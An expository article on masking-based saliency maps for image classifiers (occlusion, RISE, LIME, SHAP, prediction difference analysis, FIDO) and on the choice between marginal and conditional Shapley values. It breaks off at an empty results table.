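# Saliency maps that stay within the training distribution of an image classifier

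## How masking produces a saliency map, and why masked images can mislead

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. The network returns 1,000 probabilities for any picture. A user who sees "heron, 0.80" can't tell from that number whether the bird, the water or a watermark in the corner produced it.

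A saliency map partly explains a classifier's output by giving each pixel or region of the image a score for how much it mattered to that output, usually for one class at a time. Software displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. The scores describe the classifier and may have little to do with what a person would look at. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a photograph of several sheep to ResNet50, a widely used classifier, which assigned some probability to "cow". Their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training photographs contained few black sheep. Such a map is useful because it accurately shows which part of the image contributed to the classifier's mistake.

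Some saliency methods use the network's internals to calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Masking methods only need to run the classifier, hiding part of the picture and measuring how the predicted probability changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that work by removal, not all of them for images. They linked the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which removes a single circumstance and checks whether the effect disappears.

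### The four steps

A masking method first chooses a set of masks, each marking some parts of the image to hide. It then fills in the hidden parts, runs the classifier on every masked image, and combines the resulting probabilities into a score for each pixel or region. The filling causes most of the trouble. A standard network expects a complete grid of numbers and has no way to represent unknown pixels, so hiding a region means replacing its pixels with other values. Covert and colleagues say that after a proper removal, the output should not depend on the removed pixels at all. Blurring fails that test because a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain.

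The oldest of the four methods that matter most here is OCCLUSION. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian dog with a ball, covering the dog's face cut the probability of "pomeranian" sharply, and the top answer became "tennis ball". To turn such readings into a map, one credits each drop to the pixels under the square. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, write this as a sum over the masked images:

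$$S(\lambda)=\sum_{j}\big(p(c\mid I)-p(c\mid P_j)\big)\,M_j(\lambda)$$

Here $p(c\mid I)$ is the probability of class $c$ on the original image $I$, $P_j$ is the $j$-th masked image, and $M_j(\lambda)$ is 1 if the square covered pixel $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise. A negative score means that covering the pixel raised the probability. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which describes a method that looks inside the classifier, suggests in its appendix that such pixels may be evidence for a competing class. The size of the square is partly a matter of taste. The same appendix compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels across and reports that 35 was a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

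RISE hides many places at once. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 × 7 grid, keep each cell with probability one half, enlarge the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shift it by a random offset. Multiplying the image by this mask dims the dropped cells to zero. (Whether zero means black depends on the preparation of the image. Zeiler and Fergus subtract the average training image first, and after that a zero stands for the average colour.) The cells are coarse for a reason. Switching off pixels independently can swing the output through tiny changes that have nothing to do with content, and it leaves far too many possible masks to sample. A pixel's score is the average probability over the masks that left it visible:

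$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(c\mid I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

In this formula, $M_i(\lambda)$ marks the visible part of the image, whereas the mask for OCCLUSION marks the hidden part. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, $N$ is the number of masks, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per image for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16, another standard classifier. For comparison, they also ran a sliding square 64 pixels wide, which needs only 441 masks to cover a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels.

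LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), divides the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. It hides random selections of them and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from which superpixels are left visible. The fit gives more weight to masked images that are close to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its saliency, and the explanation is kept short by limiting how many superpixels it includes (10 in the paper's image example). The default settings, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), are 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Accounts differ on how LIME fills hidden superpixels by default. Ribeiro and colleagues describe greying them out, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes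 an average of neighbouring pixels, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) gives the superpixel's own mean colour. Some reasons for a prediction also can't be expressed as a set of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels pictures "retro" because they are sepia-toned, which is a property of the whole picture.

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, gives each region its Shapley value, which is the region's average contribution to the output over all orders in which one can reveal the regions. They proved that no other scoring of the same additive form has all three properties they wanted. One of these is that the scores add up exactly to the gap between the output on the full image and the output with everything hidden. An exact calculation needs every combination of visible and hidden regions, about $10^{15}$ of them for 50 regions, so Kernel SHAP approximates the values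 by sampling masks and fitting a weighted regression, much as LIME does. LIME gives more weight to masked images that stay near the original, while Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything.

SHAP also uses an average. In principle, it averages the classifier's output over the values the hidden pixels could have had, given the visible ones. Kernel SHAP usually draws the hidden values without looking at the visible ones, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this assumes features are independent. Pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so Kernel SHAP may fill the hole in a picture of a heron with part of a lorry.

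A small invented case shows how much the combining step does by itself. Take a photograph with a heron in the left half and reeds in the right, and treat the halves as the only two regions. Suppose the classifier gives "heron" 0.80 on the whole picture, 0.50 with only the bird visible, 0.10 with only the reeds visible and 0.02 with both hidden. From these four numbers:

- OCCLUSION scores the bird 0.70 (0.80 − 0.10) and the reeds 0.30 (0.80 − 0.50).
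- RISE scores the bird 0.65 and the reeds 0.45, each the mean of the two outputs in which that half was visible.
- SHAP scores the bird 0.59 and the reeds 0.19, which add up to 0.78, the gap between 0.80 and 0.02. LIME would agree if it weighted all masks equally and dropped its limit on superpixels.

The regions rank in the same order every time, but the distances between their scores vary. RISE makes the reeds look more than two-thirds as important as the bird because, as Covert and colleagues observe, it averages only over the masks that show a region. The absolute level of a RISE map therefore means little, and the contrast between regions is more informative.

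### What the classifier does with a grey patch

Masking assumes that the classifier's output for a masked image can be interpreted in the same way as its output for a photograph. The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the classifier's training images. An out-of-distribution input is one that this distribution would very rarely produce. The difference is one of degree. A photograph of a heron in odd evening light is slightly unusual, but the same photograph with a grey square over the heron's legs is much more unusual.

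Training makes a classifier more accurate on its training images, and its outputs on other images are mostly a by-product. A standard classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 for every image, so it has no way to indicate that an image fits none of its classes. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which a classifier of handwritten digits labelled an image of random noise as a digit with 91% confidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that revealing an oval piece of a picture on a blank canvas may lead a classifier to report a balloon.

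A grey patch can lower the probability of a class for two reasons. It may have removed evidence that the classifier was using, or it may have made the picture so strange that the output became unreliable for other reasons. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that, without retraining the classifier on masked images, one cannot tell which of the two caused the loss of performance. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) make the related objection that blurred and randomly coloured fills test how a network responds outside its training distribution, when the user wanted to know how it responds inside it.

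To see how masking can mislead, suppose we slide a smaller grey square over the heron photograph, starting again from an output of 0.80. Let $q$ be the output for a picture that lacks the covered evidence but is otherwise ordinary. The part of the drop in output from 0.80 to $q$ is due to lost evidence, and the rest is due to the grey square itself. Experimenters don't know $q$, but suppose it is 0.40 for the head, 0.78 for the reeds and 0.60 for the legs.

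| Square covers | Output for "heron" | Total drop | From lost evidence | From the grey square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Reeds | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Legs | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The mask's hard edges over the reeds look something like a signboard, so the classifier assigns some of the probability to "street sign". The grey over the legs resembles a heron's plumage, which supports the answer "heron". The OCCLUSION map therefore ranks the reeds far above the legs, and its reader concludes that the classifier recognises herons partly by their scenery, when it actually uses the legs and hardly uses the reeds. The experimenter sees only the first two columns of numbers, which are compatible with any split between the last two.

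Using more masks reduces only sampling noise. A fill that lowered every masked output by the same amount would do little harm, because all the scores in an OCCLUSION or RISE map would change about equally and keep their ranking. The harmful shifts depend on where the fill falls and what surrounds it, and they recur whenever the same region is hidden. Researchers can measure missingness bias, a systematic shift in the predicted classes caused by the masking itself. The problem probably grows with the amount hidden, although not necessarily for every fill. A 64×64-pixel square covers about 8% of a 224×224-pixel image. RISE hides about half of the image on average, although the soft edges of its masks help, and some of the masks that Kernel SHAP weights most heavily leave only one region visible.

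A black fill is safe on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the digits sit on plain black and the fill looks like more background. Photographs of herons have no equivalent colour. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) used the black fill on MNIST as a reference for how accuracy should fall as salient pixels are removed. Neither an unfamiliar fill nor retraining on masked images gave similar results. The paper argues that removal tests may be unreliable unless one knows a fill that is both uninformative and familiar to the classifier.

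Explanations that rely on a classifier's answers to unfamiliar inputs are also open to deliberate manipulation, as Qiu and colleagues note from earlier work.

### Two ways to score a map

Researchers have no true saliency map of a real classifier to compare against, so they score maps indirectly. To compute the deletion score, introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues, one sets pixels to zero in order of saliency, highest first, and records the class probability until every pixel has been removed. The score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A lower score is considered better, since removing the pixels that matter most should reduce the probability quickly. If the heron's probability is 0.80, 0.35, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01 with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels removed, the area is about 0.22. A map that removes less important pixels first might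 give 0.80, 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.01, for an area of about 0.40. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported average scores of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for the sliding square.

Such gaps are hard to interpret because the test has the same defect as the maps. Its images look less like the training images with every step. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant fill over a blur because a good classifier can guess the missing details of a small blurred region, and in deletion, they write, "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But a map can do that by highlighting places where the fill confuses the classifier. The map in the table above, which ranks the reeds second, would score better on a deletion test with grey squares than a map with the correct order. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained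 Classification* (2026) still uses the area under this kind of curve, with the training set's median colour instead of black to reduce the artefacts. The median colour probably confuses the classifier less, but it still leaves a flat patch in the image.

A localisation score measures how much of the map falls on the labelled object, which people have usually marked with a box. The pointing game counts a hit if the most salient pixel lies inside the box, and reports the share of hits. A map whose most salient pixel is on the heron therefore counts as a hit, however much saliency is spread over the reeds. Qiu and colleagues use a finer version. They measure what share of the saliency above a threshold lies inside the box, and average that share over all thresholds. Chang and colleagues report the share of the selected region that lies outside the box, so lower is better.

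Unlike deletion, these comparisons with a box don't require masked images, but they assume that the classifier relies on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that if a classifier relies partly on the road in a picture of a car, a map that correctly shows the road will score lower. A high localisation score is evidence that the map agrees with the person who drew the box. It is evidence about the classifier only if there is some other reason to think that the classifier does not use the background.

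There are several ways to keep unfamiliar images from distorting a map. One is to change what fills the hidden region. A context fill, for example, uses a generative model to produce plausible pixels based on the unhidden surroundings. Another is to give the strangest masked images less weight when combining the classifier's outputs. A method can also correct the classifier's output on masked images before using it, or use real images instead of masked ones.

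## Deciding whether the map should describe the classifier or the data

All of these repairs try to keep the classifier's inputs close to its training images. Whether that is desirable depends on what the reader wants from the map. One reader may want to know which pixels the classifier uses, and another which parts of the photograph carry information about its answer. A fill that is perfect for one reader can mislead the other.

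### Two ways to average over a hidden region

Take a mask that leaves a set $S$ of regions visible, and write $x_S$ for their contents in the picture under study. Any single fill for the hidden regions $\bar S$ is arbitrary, so one can draw many fills at random and average the outputs of the classifier $f$. The average, $v(S)$, stands for the classifier's output when only $S$ is known. Two definitions dominate:

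$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $X$ is a random image from the training distribution. The conditional average takes the fill only from images that match the visible part. If a heron's head and neck are visible, the hidden lower half will nearly always contain a heron's body. The marginal average takes the fill from any training image, regardless of what is visible, so the lower half may contain a wedding cake instead. The pasted pixels still fit together because they come from one image, but they don't fit the visible part.

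*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) lists other options. One draws every hidden feature separately, which for pixels would produce something like coloured noise. Another uses a fixed baseline, such as a grey square.

*shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating Shapley values, reports that the usual terms for the two averages are now "marginal" and "conditional". Older papers often write "interventional" for marginal and "observational" for conditional. Others write "off-manifold" and "on-manifold", where the manifold is the comparatively thin set of inputs that resemble real data. The two averages agree in general only if the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the choice between them as often the most consequential one in a Shapley calculation.

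### A classifier that reads one of two identical features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple example with two binary features that are always equal. Half of the data are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The classifier returns the first feature and ignores the second, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. We want to explain its output of 1 on the input (1,1).

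| Visible features | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With nothing visible, the first feature is 1 half of the time, so the average output is 0.5. With the first feature visible, the output is 1 whatever the fill. The two columns differ only when the second feature alone is visible. The conditional draw then always sets the first feature to 1, because the first feature is always 1 when the second is. The marginal draw doesn't depend on the second feature and sets the first to 0 half of the time, so the classifier is run on (0,1), an input that never occurs.

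Hiding the first feature of the complete input therefore lowers the output by 1 − 1 = 0 under the conditional draw and by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the marginal draw. Hiding the second does not change the output under either draw. An OCCLUSION map with conditional fills would score both features zero, even though the output depends entirely on their contents. Each feature can be inferred from the other, so hiding one at a time removes no information.

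Shapley values avoid this by averaging over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. Under the conditional draw, the first feature adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if revealed first and 1 − 1 = 0 if revealed second, for an average of 0.25. The second feature also gets 0.25, by the same calculation. Under the marginal draw, the first feature adds 0.5 in either order and the second adds nothing, so their values are 0.5 and 0. Both pairs add up to 0.5, the gap between the output on (1,1) and the average output.

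The marginal values, 0.5 and 0, correctly show that the classifier uses only the first feature, so overwriting the second by hand will change nothing. The conditional values, 0.25 and 0.25, correctly show that the two features are equally informative about the output, since someone who saw only the second feature could still guess the output every time. It would be a mistake to infer from the conditional values that the classifier uses the second feature, or from the marginal values that its output is unrelated to that feature.

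If herons and reeds always appeared together in the training images, and the classifier used only the heron, a conditional Shapley map would still mark both equally. The map could therefore mislead a user who wants to know whether the classifier would recognise a heron in a car park.

### The argument from intervention

SHAP's definition uses the conditional average, but Kernel SHAP usually substitutes the marginal average. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

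Their argument relies on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but pushing its needle down does not make rain more likely. In the same way, Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of an object from the numbers that enter the program. The two normally coincide, but one can overwrite some of the numbers and leave the object as it is. Overwriting the inputs in $S$ has no effect on the distribution of the other inputs, so

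$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $Y$ is the program's output and $do$ marks a value that someone has set. The right-hand side is the marginal average. This derivation needs no knowledge of how the features cause one another in the world. It needs only the premise that a program's inputs cause its output, which nobody disputes.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, in which each feature's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. On simulated data and on motion recordings from smartphones, marginal Shapley values came closer to these contributions than conditional ones. This is weak evidence, because for a linear model that product is exactly the marginal Shapley value, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The marginal estimates could differ from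 it only through sampling error, so the case for the marginal draw depends on the causal argument.

The best reply is that setting an input is a clear operation, but the classifier's response to it may be an accident of training. If we replace the classifier in the example with $2x_1-x_2$, the outputs on (0,0) and (1,1) stay the same, so we could not tell the two programs apart with any amount of data from this distribution. Yet the marginal Shapley values change from 0.5 and 0 to 1 and −0.5, while the conditional values stay at 0.25 each. A defender of the marginal draw can answer that these are different programs, and that anyone who enters (0,1) will notice. I find that convincing for someone who worries about tampering, but other users will never encounter the inputs on which the programs differ.

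### The argument from the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generalise this reply in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Real data obey constraints. If $x_1=x_2$ for all real data, for example, adding any multiple of $x_1-x_2$ to a classifier's output leaves that output unchanged on real data. The resulting classifiers have different marginal Shapley values but the same conditional Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues call on-manifold.

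They showed what this can hide by using a network that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when the entry for sex is flipped. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

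A defender of the marginal draw would say the zero is literally true, because the new network no longer responds to the entry for sex. But the network presumably infers much the same information from the other entries, so an auditor who took the zero as proof of equal treatment would have misread it. The conditional values can mislead in the opposite direction, by giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to the health records of 25,535 people, without body mass index. When they included that index among the features to explain, it still received conditional credit, and the other features received less. This is useful for finding a hidden proxy, although they note that a plain analysis of correlations can do that too.

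Another of Frye and colleagues' experiments is harder to dispute, because the correct explanation is known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly, so an explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. The marginal values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. The conditional values failed far less often.

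The failures come from the splicing. Combining half of a "0" point with half of a "1" point produces an outlier no matter which features are being studied, so the detector flags the point because it was spliced, not because of those features. The heron's neck that ends in a wedding cake has the same defect. Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional averages here from the formula that generated the data, but nobody has such a formula for photographs.

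For images, one has to estimate the conditional average, since hardly any two photographs share exactly the same visible pixels. Frye and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first trains a generative model to draw plausible complete images from the visible pixels, then averages the classifier's outputs on them. The second trains a surrogate, a separate network that predicts the classifier's output on the complete image from the visible pixels, without generating the hidden ones, which are replaced by a special value. Many different complete images could share the same visible pixels, so the surrogate minimises its squared error by predicting the classifier's average output on them, which is the conditional average.

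On MNIST digits, the surrogate's mean squared error was 0.0121, against 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0448 for marginal splices. The conditional average minimises this error by definition, so the marginal result shows only that the marginal average is a different quantity. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model for the same precision. But each new classifier needs a new surrogate, whereas one generative model works for all classifiers of the same data. Both the surrogate and the generative model can introduce errors. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), marginal methods query the classifier on implausible inputs, while conditional methods inherit the mistakes of whatever model estimates the distribution.

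The conditional maps of the digits concentrated on the pen strokes and a few key gaps, while the marginal maps were fainter and more diffuse. Frye and colleagues attributed the difference to the masks. Under marginal splicing, the network gave informative outputs only when nearly all the pixels were visible, so the masks that hid very few pixels contributed most of the map.

The conditional maps are easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate or useful. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of Shapley values on tables of risk data, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. The explanations made participants more confident, but no version made their decisions more accurate. The study included no images, and its conditional version only gave more weight to similar records, so it doesn't show which draw is better for photographs.

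### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues regard both averages as legitimate and choose between them by purpose. Their example for the marginal average is an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. Changing a feature that the bank's model ignores will not help. Chen and colleagues trained a model on records from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each average, and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This was expected because, for a linear model, the marginal value measures the effect of setting a feature to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing related ones, which they often cannot do in practice.

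Their example for the conditional draw is a search for genes that influence how leukaemia responds to drugs. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response from those 40. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. A dropped gene may be the one that matters, so a biologist wants the whole group to share the credit. Ranking by conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal values.

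A faster method worked about as well as conditional values. Chen and colleagues fitted an Elastic Net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated features, and used marginal values. This took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for conditional values took six hours.

Frye and colleagues explain why we can learn about the world from conditional values. If the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones, the conditional average is $p(y\mid x_S)$, the true probability of the class given the visible features. They checked this on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets. The gains in accuracy from adding each feature matched the conditional values of the original model.

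It is possible to predict an outcome without understanding it. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In its simplified model, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Eating 100 units of carbohydrate is enough to explain a reading of 125, but the same reading on an empty stomach suggests diabetes. For a given reading, a high carbohydrate intake therefore lowers the probability of diabetes, and its Shapley value makes breakfast look protective.

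The marginal draw would not fix this, because a good classifier does subtract the effect of breakfast. The negative score therefore describes the classifier correctly but is misleading about the disease. Martin and Haufe instead intervene on the other features in a causal diagram of the world, whereas Janzing and colleagues intervene only on the program's inputs. Martin and Haufe's method gives the carbohydrates no credit in the example, but it requires a causal diagram, which the data alone generally cannot supply. Someone hoping to learn about a disease from a classifier of scans would face the same difficulty, with pixels in place of named variables.

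Chen and colleagues' advice also has a gap for image classifiers. They recommend the marginal draw for most uses of explanation, where the goal is to understand the model itself. But all of their experiments use linear models, which follow the same rule on strange inputs as on ordinary ones. A neural network may not, so its marginal map may mostly record its responses to splices. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues suggest describing the data by independent underlying factors, for which the two averages are equal. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) takes a step in this direction for radar images, using the image generator StyleGAN2 to translate between pictures and a much shorter list of numbers.

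### The dispute since 2025

Recent papers disagree on which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional version has become standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal version, and that existing packages offer no confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises researchers to name the version they computed, but this survey itself mislabels Frye and colleagues' values as interventional, although their formula is the conditional average.

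Li and Ting (2025) take a firmer position in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*. They define a valid attribution as one that the data distribution supports, and see "limited practical applications" for the alternative. *ExplainerPFN* deals with the case where an outsider has a classifier's past predictions but can't run it on new inputs, so only an explanation based on the data is possible.

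*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) questions how much the choice can help when features are strongly correlated. It proves that if two such features have equal causal effects, conditional Shapley values rank them no more reliably than marginal ones. In the two-feature example, the conditional values are tied, so it may be unreasonable to expect a ranking. When the effects differed slightly in the paper's simulations, the order of the pair still flipped often, at a rate of 0.479 for marginal values and 0.337 for conditional ones. According to the paper, however, the software used for the conditional values does not implement that version exactly.

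### Seams and likely contents

In photographs, a marginal splice separates the heron from its usual reeds, which is what a person debugging the classifier wants, but it also creates a seam that no camera would record. A clean picture of a heron in a car park would separate the bird from the reeds without creating a seam. Such a picture would be rare in the training distribution, but nothing in it would look unlike a photograph.

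A context fill replaces a hidden region using its surroundings, which avoids a visible seam but tends to restore what usually appears there. It approximates a draw from the conditional distribution, so it tends to replace hidden reeds with more reeds. FIDO, the method of Chang and colleagues, uses this kind of fill. If the fill restores a hidden beak from the rest of the head, the classifier's output barely falls, and the beak gets a low score even if the classifier relies on it.

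## Filling the hidden region from its surroundings

How much a context fill restores depends on how much of the image it uses. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) filled a small hole using only a thin border around it. Their method, prediction difference analysis, builds on a 2008 technique of the same name that hid one feature at a time and filled it independently of the others.

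### One patch at a time

Zintgraf and colleagues slide a 10 × 10 pixel window over the image and place a 14 × 14 box around it, leaving a two-pixel border. They model which colours tend to occur together in the box with a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve over many pixels at once. They draw ten fills for the window from this distribution, given the border pixels, run the classifier on each, and average the probabilities. They assume that a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels, and in the same way everywhere in the image, so they use one distribution for every position.

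The score of a window $w$ is its weight of evidence, a difference in log-odds:

$$\mathrm{WE}_w=\log_2\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}-\log_2\frac{p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})}{1-p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})}$$

Here $p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})$ is the average over the ten fills. If "heron" has probability 0.80 on the photograph and 0.50 on average after filling, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and the window scores 2. Log-odds change faster near probabilities of 0 and 1, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 counts about twelve times as much as a fall from 0.55 to 0.50. Each pixel gets the mean score of the windows that covered it.

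A pixel scores highly only if the classifier responds to it and it is hard to predict from its neighbours. On pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, the maps stayed closer to the object than maps made by pasting in patches from the same place in other photographs. The patch-based maps also marked pixels that were easily predicted from their neighbours. This comparison is only an illustration, because Zintgraf and colleagues chose the pictures to show a range of behaviour and reported no scores for it.

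The method is also slow. A 10-pixel window has 46,225 positions in a 224-pixel image, so with ten fills at each position the classifier runs about 460,000 times. One picture took 20 minutes with the small classifier AlexNet and 70 with VGG. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that a model of small patches ignores the rest of the picture, although the same patch can mean different things in different scenes. Because the method hides one window at a time, it can also miss redundant evidence. If either the heron's head or its legs are enough for the classifier, hiding a window in one of them changes its output little.

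### Searching for a region with FIDO

FIDO, the method of Chang and colleagues, hides scattered pixels together and searches for the combination that matters most. For a hidden region $r$, it estimates the conditional average from the previous section with fills from a generative model $p_G$:

$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})\approx\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim p_G(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},x_r)\big]$$

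A mask $z$ has the value 1 for every pixel to keep and 0 for every pixel to hide. The classifier then receives

$$\phi(x,z)=z\odot x+(1-z)\odot\hat x$$

where $\hat x$ is an image drawn from $p_G$ given the kept pixels. FIDO measures the response by the log-odds $s=\log p(c)-\log(1-p(c))$.

There are two things to search for, both from earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal. The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. The preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps the prediction alive when everything else is hidden. As quantities to minimise, they are

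$$L_{\text{del}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[s(\phi(x,z))+\lambda\lVert 1-z\rVert_1\big]$$

$$L_{\text{pres}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-s(\phi(x,z))+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

The term with $\lambda$ counts the hidden pixels in the first formula and the kept pixels in the second. With $\lambda=0.001$, for example, keeping another 1,000 pixels is worthwhile only if it raises the log-odds by more than 1. (Chang and colleagues print the two penalties the other way round, which contradicts their own definition of $z$.)

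An image of $U$ pixels has $2^U$ possible masks, too many to try them all. FIDO instead gives each pixel its own probability $\theta_u$ of being kept, draws masks as $U$ independent Bernoulli variables, and searches over the probabilities. The final $\theta$ is the saliency map for the preservation objective, and $1-\theta$ is the map for the deletion objective.

A coin toss has no useful gradient, since a slight change in $\theta_u$ nearly always leaves the result the same. The Concrete distribution replaces the toss with a smooth function of $\theta_u$ and a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1:

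$$z_u=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\theta_u}{1-\theta_u}+\log\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\right]\right)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the temperature $t=0.1$ that Chang and colleagues use, about nine draws in ten fall within 0.1 of either end when $\theta_u=0.5$, so the mask is nearly binary but still has a gradient. The gradient is slightly biased. The whole procedure runs as follows:

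1. Set every $\theta_u$ to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks from the current $\theta$.
3. For each mask, generate the hidden pixels from the kept ones.
4. Run the classifier on the filled images and calculate the objective.
5. Adjust $\theta$ along the gradient, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate that starts at 0.05 and falls linearly.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 batches and return $\theta$.

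In most experiments, the mask is a 56 × 56 grid that FIDO enlarges to the size of the image, and a small penalty discourages differences between neighbouring cells. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps. Unlike OCCLUSION or LIME, FIDO needs the classifier's gradients, so it doesn't work when only the classifier's outputs are available.

Chang and colleagues prefer the preservation objective because the deletion objective is easier to satisfy by accident. ImageNet has 999 classes besides "heron", and a few odd pixels may push the probability towards any of them. Adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that fool a classifier, work in the same way. Raising the probability of one particular class, as the preservation objective requires, is harder. Their deletion maps also had more stray specks, especially with a plain-colour fill. They used the preservation objective for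 everything that followed.

The preservation objective works less well when evidence is redundant. In the previous section's two-feature example, a perfect generator can restore either feature if the other is kept, so the objective does not favor keeping the one the classifier uses.

### What the six fills achieved

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills. Three don't use the surroundings of the hidden pixels: the average colour of the training data, a blurred copy of the image, and random colours. The other three use context. "Local" averages the visible pixels in a 15 × 15 window. The variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the visible part of the image into a short code and reconstructs a complete image from that code. Contextual Attention (CA) is a GAN, a generator trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish the generator's output from real photographs.

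They first measured the share of pixels with $\theta>0.5$ that lay outside the labelled box on 1,971 ImageNet images, with ResNet as the classifier. CA had the smallest share. They then computed two benchmark scores on all 50,000 validation images.

To measure localisation error, one draws the smallest box around the salient pixels and counts an error if its overlap with the labelled box is at most half the area the two boxes cover together. To compute the saliency metric, one crops the photograph to the same smallest box, enlarges the crop to full size and runs the classifier on it. The score is $\log\max(a,0.05)-\log p$, where $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class. A crop of a quarter of the image with probability 0.50 scores −0.69, while the full image with probability 0.80 scores 0.22. Lower is better for both measures.

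| Source of the box | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
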